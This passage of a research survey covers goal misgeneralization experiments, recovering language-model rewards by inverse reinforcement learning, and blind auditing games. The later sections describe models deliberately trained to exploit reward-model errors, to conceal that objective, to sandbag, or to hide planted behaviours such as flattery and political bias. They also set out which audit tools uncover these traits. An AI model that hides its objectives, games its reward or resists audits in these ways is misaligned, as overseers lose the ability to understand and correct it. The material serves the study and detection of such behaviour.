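| Goal and start moved, path leads to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula picks out the incompetent policy, but it rates the misgeneralizing and robust policies equally, and only the reward separates them. The comparison also somewhat favoured the "agent" explanation, because the devices' only input was the kind of square in front of them. None of them could follow a rule like "turn left at this square", and a richer set of rules might have fitted the misgeneralizing path better. Langosco and colleagues concede that good weights are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. In their games, they counted outcomes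 instead.

### CoinRun, the mazes, and Keys and Chests

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

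An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when the coin had never been moved during training, so it may have had some influence. *CoinRun* (2023) retrained the standard agent and found that it beat a baseline by 3.63%, but suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins.

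The first maze experiment had the same structure: a mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where the red line didn't block the way to it. This is a weaker example of a wrong goal, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. It counts as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

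In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen, which is hard to explain as a sensible way of opening chests.

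CoinRun also shows that two components trained together can learn different objectives. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so the critic seemed to assign high value to the wall at the end of the level.

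Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the actor was also heading for it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before. The actor's proxy was therefore "move right" while the critic's was "get to the wall", so a tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong.

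### How many disagreement cases training needs

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the agents pursue the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied the range of positions instead. When they placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

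*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured the effect of smaller shares in three mazes of 13 by 13 squares.

| Environment | Specified goal | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Disagreement levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
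| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The dish maze forces the clearest choice, because the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object.

The share of disagreement levels in training, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random and maximises the average reward, needed a share of around 10% to keep the specified return high on disagreement levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. At smaller shares, the specified return on disagreement levels fell and the proxy return rose, while the agents still did well on ordinary levels. A proxy return is hard to define for Keys and Chests, so the measure there was the number of keys the mouse was carrying. In a level with three chests, carrying more than three keys suggests that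 the agent is pursuing the proxy.

These thresholds depend on details unrelated to the goals, so CoinRun's 2% is not a safe rule of thumb for other components. In the dish maze, the researchers made the dish more prominent by encoding its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When each position was encoded once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. More training also helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, the dish agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but at lower shares ordinary training still did worse than most of the alternatives described below, even after 1.5 billion steps.

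### Searching for levels with high regret

In all these tests, the researchers knew which proxy to look for because they had built it into the training levels. Someone testing a real component usually doesn't know the proxy in advance. The method in the same minimax-regret paper offers a partial solution, although it was designed for training rather than detection.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are disagreement cases. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at this agent. The paper proves more generally that if the fraction α of disagreement levels is no larger than the shortfall ε that training tolerates, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy on every level. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the biases of the training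 process, which the theorem does not cover.

The alternative is to train against regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible specified return on a level. An adversary picks levels that maximise the agent's regret, and the agent learns to minimise it. The proxy-following agent has an average regret of at most 0.01 on randomly drawn levels, but the adversary can train it entirely on disagreement levels, where its regret may be as high as 1. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels it meets in use, provided the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, the guarantee can be weaker.

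Looking for low reward instead of high regret doesn't work. When the researchers tried it in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, because no policy could do better. A tester searching for a wrong goal has the same reason to prefer regret, since many inputs on which a component scores badly are just hard.

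The practical methods approximate the adversary with a stock of 4,096 levels, chosen for their high estimated regret. One method, PLR⊥, only replays levels it drew at random, while another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to them. At a share of 1% in Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed, but every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the cheese. ACCEL succeeded in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level.

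Without that help, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. It had to use the highest return achieved so far on a level as its estimate of the best possible return. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so this estimate could be too low, and the estimated regret could then be small even on a level where the agent was failing.

The adversaries usually picked disagreement levels far more often than chance, although nobody had told them what the proxy was. They still needed a way to reach those levels. When α was zero and ACCEL's changes could not move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could not find any disagreement levels. When its changes could put the cheese anywhere, it prevented misgeneralization even with α at zero. So a tester need not suspect the corner in particular, but must at least think to vary the cheese's position. The tester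 also needs a reward that remains correct in unusual situations, and the paper concedes that real reward functions may be wrong in those situations.

A good average can also hide failures in specific cases. The researchers tested agents in one maze layout with the cheese in 122 different positions. More advanced methods produced agents that handled more of these positions, but some agents that did well overall still failed at certain positions.

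### Finding the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The network went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy on mazes held back from the fitting. The network tends to go to the cheese when it is close by, so neither "cheese" nor "corner" alone describes its behaviour well.

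About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels visually and found 11 that were most active at the cheese's location. To test whether these channels affect what the agent does, they replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's location.

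The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large value, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. In mazes without cheese, the average probability per step (a geometric mean) of taking the direct path to the target was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. It was also harder to steer the agent to targets far from the route to the top right corner.

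This is much stronger evidence of an internal goal than behaviour alone provides. But the agent still sometimes goes to the corner, even though it represents the cheese and uses that representation, so a tester who found only the cheese channels could wrongly conclude that it had learned the specified goal. Mini and colleagues identified circuits only for the cheese goal. They did not explain how the network represents the corner, which is what a safety tester would most like to know.

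### A policy that people can read

A tester could avoid this kind of investigation if the policy were readable from the start. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree as the policy. Each branching point compares one feature of the situation with a threshold, and each endpoint gives an action.

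Earlier methods often trained a neural network and then fitted a decision tree to its behaviour. The tree can behave very differently from the network, so reading it may reveal little about the policy that training produced. SYMPOL trains the tree itself. This is difficult because training relies on how a small change in each parameter affects the result, and a small change usually doesn't alter a yes-or-no decision. SYMPOL rounds each branch to yes or no when it runs the tree, but ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust the parameters. The critic is still a neural network, but it doesn't choose the actions, so the policy remains readable.

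Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree to control an agent in DistShift, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square and avoid lava. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training. By reading the tree, the researchers could see that the agent had learned a rule suited to that layout instead of a general way of finding the goal, before they tested it on any other layout. When they then moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, which confirmed the problem. They went on to retrain the tree on varied layouts.

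Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, presents the case as a detection of goal misgeneralization. That label is doubtful, because an agent that gets stuck reaches neither the goal nor any obvious substitute. This looks more like the loss of skill that Langosco and colleagues distinguish from goal misgeneralization. But the tester hardly needs the label, because the tree shows which features the agent relies on and so which changes are likely to break it. The hypothetical router that always picks the longer answer would be even easier to diagnose, because its tree would have a single branching point that compares lengths.

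Policies quickly become hard to interpret as they grow. SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average, and Marton and colleagues regard policies made of hundreds of trees as too complex to interpret. The maze network has 3.5 million parameters, and a careful study explained only part of one of its goals. The small language model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned has nearly a thousand times as many parameters. It also has no true reward function, so a tester can't simply compare the two returns.

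## Reconstructing a language model's reward from its outputs

An auditor may have only the text a language model writes to work from. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. If the inferred reward differs from the one the designers specified, the model may have learned a different objective. Roboticists used IRL widely before a few research groups tried it on language models.

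### From two sets of outputs to a reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in the same terms as a game, except that the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one) to produce the next state. Studies that try to recover the reward often simplify further by treating a whole response as one action.

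They examine models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model scores the language model's responses, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline, which is the model as it was before RLHF. The auditor then takes three steps:

1. Give the trained model and the baseline the same prompts and collect their responses.
2. Fit a reward that scores the trained model's responses above the baseline's. A common choice is R(o) = w·h(o) + b, where h(o) is a list of numbers that a frozen language model computes from the response o. Fitting changes only w and b.
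3. Compare the result with the reward used in training. This is possible only in experiments where that reward is known.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, set out the mathematics behind the second step. Let π_B(o | x) be the probability that the baseline gives response o to prompt x, and π_T(o | x) the same for the trained model. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then

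π_T(o | x) = π_B(o | x) exp(R(x, o)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, o) = β log(π_T(o | x) / π_B(o | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response has the higher reward. Suppose the baseline answers a prompt politely half the time and rudely half the time, while the trained model is polite 90% of the time. With β = 1, the polite answer's reward must be higher than the rude answer's by log(0.9/0.5) − log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 2.2.

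Beigi and colleagues don't need these probabilities. They train a reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five responses to the same prompt, the other four of which come from the baseline. The probability the network assigns to response i is exp(R_i) divided by the sum of exp(R_j) over all five, so Z(x) cancels.

The method recovers what training changed, which may be only part of what the model pursues. For example, if the baseline already favoured long answers and RLHF didn't change that preference, the ratio of probabilities doesn't show it.

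### How closely the recovered reward matches

In an early demonstration, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then recovered a reward from each model and tested it on 500 online comments, half of them toxic. As a control, they repeated this with models whose RLHF had gone badly and had barely changed their output.

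| Reward recovered from | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 50% | 0.8% | about 75% |
| 410M model | 95.2% | 26% | about 85% |
| 70M model, bad RLHF | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 410M model, bad RLHF | 18.4% | 2.4% | 58% |

The accuracies in the table are calculated from the error rates and are lower than the paper's headline figures of 84.15% and 88.52%. On both sets of figures, the larger model gave the more accurate reward, although it also raised many more false alarms. The control matters because the researchers paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones from the baseline, so the reward could have picked up toxicity from the pairing regardless of what the model had learned. The failure on badly trained models suggests that the information did come from the outputs.

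Agreement with the original classifier was weaker, with the 410M reward giving the same verdict on only 72% of the comments. In 14.6% of cases it was right where the classifier was wrong, which Joselowitz and colleagues count in its favour. For an auditor this is a defect, because the classifier's mistakes were part of the reward used to train the model. The published rates imply that the classifier misjudged 83 of the 500 comments and that the recovered reward repeated only 10 of those mistakes. Some of this difference may just reflect different thresholds for toxicity, since the recovered reward classified far more comments as toxic.

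The recovered reward was also more sensitive to wording than the classifier's score. When the researchers rephrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia page, the classifier's score rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but the 410M reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the fit by concentrating on difficult pairs, which the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. These pairs rule out more candidate rewards than easy ones, such as a polite response and an abusive one, which almost any reward that penalizes abuse will order correctly. Their method adds a correction term to the reward, fitted only to these "failures" and under stricter requirements. It starts with clear errors, moves on to subtler ones, and gradually reduces the extra weight.

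It can find failures using toxicity labels, or without labels by looking for pairs with a small or negative difference in reward. The results below are for rewards recovered from Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance that a random non-toxic text outscores a random toxic one. The distance is a simplified version of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2.

| Fitting method | AUC | Distance from the training reward |
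|---|---|---|
| Standard (maximum entropy) | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels was the best classifier. On 10,000 held-out comments, it was right in 1,001 cases where the standard method was wrong, and wrong in 457 where the standard method was right, a net gain of 5.4 percentage points. Patel and colleagues write that it also came closest to the training reward, but in their own results it ended up further away than the standard method. An auditor who judged these rewards by how well they detect toxicity would pick the one least faithful to the training reward.

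A pair may count as a failure because the reward is mistaken, in which case extra weight helps, or because the trained model happened to write the worse response that time, in which case extra weight does harm. The theorem doesn't rule out this harm. It proves that extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but this is true of wrong constraints too. When few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one, the method did no better than standard fitting and sometimes slightly worse.

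By 2026, researchers had applied the method to larger models. Beigi and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and trained it against five known reward models, one at a time. The rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and they ranked 83.8% to 87.8% of response pairs the same way. Results were similar for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The method used about 50,000 pairs of responses, and with 5,000 the correlation fell to 0.79.

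Beigi and colleagues also split the recovered reward into parts that people can interpret, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. For a model that had learned to pad its answers, they found 22 suspect features and grouped them into verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. A score based on such features detected padded answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple length check. But selecting the features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, and they acknowledge that this limits the method's use against faults nobody anticipated.

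### Keeping a range of possible rewards

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a single recovered reward can look more certain than it is. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this when they saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the rewards recovered from the 70M model classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties to toxic text while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text.

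Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead. Their reward is R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed list of features of the response and θ holds one weight for each. Before seeing any evidence, they give every weight a bell curve centred on zero. They then model the probability that the trained model's response o⁺ beats the baseline's o⁻ as

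P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

where α is a fixed scale. Bayes' rule raises the probability of values of θ that predict the observed pairs well. The exact result is intractable, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They divide the pairs into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

The log determinant of the covariance matrix measures the distribution's overall spread, so a lower value means a narrower distribution. For Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, it was −196 after fitting in a single round and −897 after five. This drop is the total over all the weights. If the features are the model's 2,048 hidden activations, the typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller after five rounds than after one. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, at 76.0% for the single round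 and 75.2% for five.

A narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward. It covers only linear combinations of the chosen features, and it would narrow around the best of those even if the true reward were something else. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the evidence is used in one round or split across five, so unless the five rounds used more data, the extra narrowing came from the approximation.

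The distribution also gives an estimate of how uncertain the reward is for each response. Bou and colleagues separate uncertainty about the weights from uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, as with a borderline comment. To test the first kind, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how well different signals identified the resulting responses. The reward's variance had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward, and an ordinary toxicity classifier was close to chance.

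The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the fitting data, mostly because of how the variance is calculated. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i, the variance of the reward is the sum of sᵢ²φᵢ(o)². The features are centred on the fitting data, so this sum grows as a response moves away from that data. The diagnostic therefore flags unusual text, where nobody should trust the recovered reward. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the audited model relies on the keywords.

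The method worked better on larger models. Accuracy on pairs rose from 75.2% with Llama-3.2-1B to 77.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUC for single texts rose from 0.83 to 0.92. When Bou and colleagues repeated the test with a reward for helpfulness, accuracy was lower and almost the same for both models (72.5% and 72.9%).

### Training a new model on the recovered reward

All four studies also run the process forwards. They train the baseline again with the recovered reward in place of the original and check whether the new model behaves like the first. Joselowitz and colleagues measured how often each version's text was toxic:

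| Version | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Trained on a reward recovered after bad RLHF | 16.51% | 23.60% |

The 70M result is a reasonable success. The 410M result provides very little evidence, because even the original reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. Almost any harmless reward would have produced a similar result.

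In Patel and colleagues' test on a 360-million-parameter model, the failure-weighted reward reduced toxicity to about 6% and the standard one to 9%. The original reward reduced it to 4%.

Retraining a model on the recovered reward can expose errors that accuracy on pairs misses. When Bou and colleagues used the reward from their first round, the new model learned to answer toxic prompts with meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward. Training searches for high-scoring responses, including kinds that neither the baseline nor the first trained model would normally write, so it can find cases where the recovered reward differs from the original.

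Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare their retrained models with the originals, and it preferred the retrained ones 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But they also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the baseline to favour the original's responses over its own without fitting a separate reward. This copied the original slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1% for the retrained model. *rePIRL* (2026), which recovers rewards to train reasoning models, likewise notes that one can learn a nearly optimal policy from an expert's outputs without learning its reward.

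A successful copy shows that the recovered reward contains enough information to push this baseline towards similar behaviour on similar prompts, but not that the first model pursued that reward. The penalty for moving away from the baseline also keeps both models close to the same starting point, so some resemblance is likely anyway.

### Learned objective or summary of outputs?

Finding an objective that fits a model's past behaviour is not evidence that the model has that goal. The formula for R(x, o) yields a "reward" for almost any two models, even if they differ only by random damage to the weights.

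A reward with a few thousand weights is much more compact than a restatement of the outputs, and it can count as the learned objective if it also predicts what the model does on unfamiliar inputs. The published tests are weaker evidence of this than their accuracies suggest. Classifying comments that people wrote tests whether the reward recognises toxicity, but not whether it predicts the model's next response. Accuracy on pairs does test a prediction about the model, but on prompts much like those used for fitting, where a proxy may agree with the specified objective.

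All four studies also judge their reconstructed rewards against the one used in training, which assumes that the model learned it. A real audit has to test that assumption. When the 410M model's reconstructed reward disagreed with the classifier on 28% of comments, the fitting may have been inaccurate, or the model may have learned something slightly different from the classifier, and the experiment doesn't show which. Beigi and colleagues succeeded in tracing padded answers, but the reward model itself favoured length, so the method exposed a bad training signal rather than misgeneralization.

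There may be no published attempt yet to recover the reward of a single adapter, connector or router. An adapter looks like the easiest case, since an auditor can isolate its effect by comparing outputs with it on and off. The recovered reward would still describe the adapter and its frozen model together. For a connector, an auditor could compare the receiver's answers with and without the latent message, but this would show only how the message affects those answers.

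A better test of the method would use a model already known to have learned something other than its training reward. The auditor would recover a reward from the model's ordinary outputs, use it to predict the model's choices in cases where the recovered and training rewards disagree, and only then look at what the model chose.

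## Audits of models with a planted objective

To score a detection method, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know, and the surest way to get one is to train the objective in themselves. In a blind auditing game, a "red team" trains an undesired objective into a model. One or more "blue teams" investigate the model without knowing what the red team did, and the red team compares their findings with the known answer. The maze researchers also built in the proxy themselves, but the investigators in an auditing game have to work out what to look for.

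### A model that exploits reward-model errors

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four blue teams audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that did whatever it believed reward models score highly.

The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. It then trained the model on synthetic documents, including made-up blog posts and academic papers, that presented these errors as real. One of Anthropic's researchers said in an online discussion that this training alone did not make the model exploit the errors. The red team next reinforced the model for exploiting 47 of them. The resulting model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the red team also trained it never to say so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise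 such admissions.

To check what the model had learned, the researchers tested it on the remaining five errors and on new errors that they introduced only at test time. A model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to exploit an error it had only read about, but a model trying to get a high score would. The model tended to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not training had reinforced that behavior.

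Anthropic argues that only the reward model's score connects the 52 behaviours, so the model must exploit the five held-out errors, which training did not reinforce, to raise that score. But the synthetic documents also discussed language models exploiting these errors, so the model may exploit the five because it learned to act like the language models in the documents. To separate the two explanations, the red team would need an error that, according to the documents, reward models make but language models do not exploit.

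### What the four teams found

After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The team had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer attributed the behaviour to reward-model errors and listed all 52 behaviours. Three of the four teams succeeded. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and the team that failed was the only one without the training data.

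The teams began by chatting with the model and recording its odd replies. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer as private notes, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to see which concepts were active inside the model. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that discussed reward-model errors. They could then read the full list of errors there or ask the model for it.

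One researcher on the best-performing team found this data in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which autoencoder features became active, and checked which training texts activated the same features. At first the researchers thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. They later used the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found the documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents are about unintended AI behaviour, so the match didn't depend on anything inside the model.

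The autoencoder was more useful than a search of the training data when the auditor's starting point gave less of a hint about the objective. Searching the data for the chocolate omelette recipe turns up only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes that recipe are about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they cause the model to add the chocolate. This is better evidence for an auditor because it traces the odd behaviour to a cause.

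Four teams are too few to show whether access to the data made the difference. If access didn't matter and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

Such a game is hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play blind again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform on tests, reports this problem. With ten planted models and one blue team, it could not estimate detection rates. Several of its methods showed promise only after the game, when everyone knew which models were underperforming, and the paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the methods would have worked blind.

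### Automated investigators

A software agent can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the reward-model game in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. At the 13% success rate, ten independent runs would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise it.

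The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on a new one. They report that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, which fits the experience of the human teams.

The same project produced two other agents. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

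### The 56 AuditBench models

A test on one planted objective can't show whether a method works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others depend on context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

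The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model playing PRISM-4 had confessed, and rewrote its replies to remove the confessions. One version of the anti-confession training taught the model to imitate the rewritten replies. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also taught it to avoid the original confessions, and brought the confession rates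 down to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

Both stages trained LoRA adapters, which the researchers then added together. Each AuditBench model is therefore a standard model with an adapter that carries the hidden behaviour, but the auditor investigates the model and adapter combined.

Training of this kind can add unplanned faults. In the first version of the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The affected models learned to invent the user's next message, and did so in 20.3% of the audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues sampled. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An undetected fault like this could have distracted auditors or helped them tell how a model had been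 trained.

The benchmark's investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most configurations it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, so every overall score is based on 896 runs.

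Ten guesses is a generous allowance. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so the scores measure how often the agent finds one that is there, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

### Which tools helped

Three of the tools sample from the model in unusual ways. Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" form, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns the target's responses to all of them.

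| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion, the tool with the best overall score, worked much better on some models than on others. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to imitate the rewritten replies, and in 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Its overall score implies an average of about 31% on the demonstration-trained half of the benchmark. Document-trained models were trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, and text completion prompts them to produce similar text. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations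 with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

User sampling, in which the model writes as the user, produced the clearest success on a behaviour that depends on a cue. The agent rarely discovered through chat that a model was favouring Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, it did so in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a demonstration-trained one, neither of which had undergone KTO. When writing as the user, the model often claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent the cue, which an auditor normally has to think of before testing it, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

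The five white-box tools read or change the model's activations. Two of them steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations, and a third uses sparse autoencoders. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations. On document-trained models without KTO, the tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models without KTO. After KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones.

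Individual white-box tools sometimes helped the agent find what it had missed by chatting. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with an autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

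### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated the tools without the agent, by asking a model that knew the hidden behaviour whether each tool's output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that do well in such tests often fail to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents underuse good tools. Agents given unscaffolded text completion never tried it in two thirds of runs, and they succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents that could prefill the model's reply often began it with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to work out how to use the tool well.

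Misleading evidence also distracts agents from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They succeeded in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17 on models that defer to users who are wrong, but their successes fell from 60 to 37 on models that withhold information to protect animals. Honesty steering, which is supposed to make a model more truthful, often made it confess to faults it didn't have.

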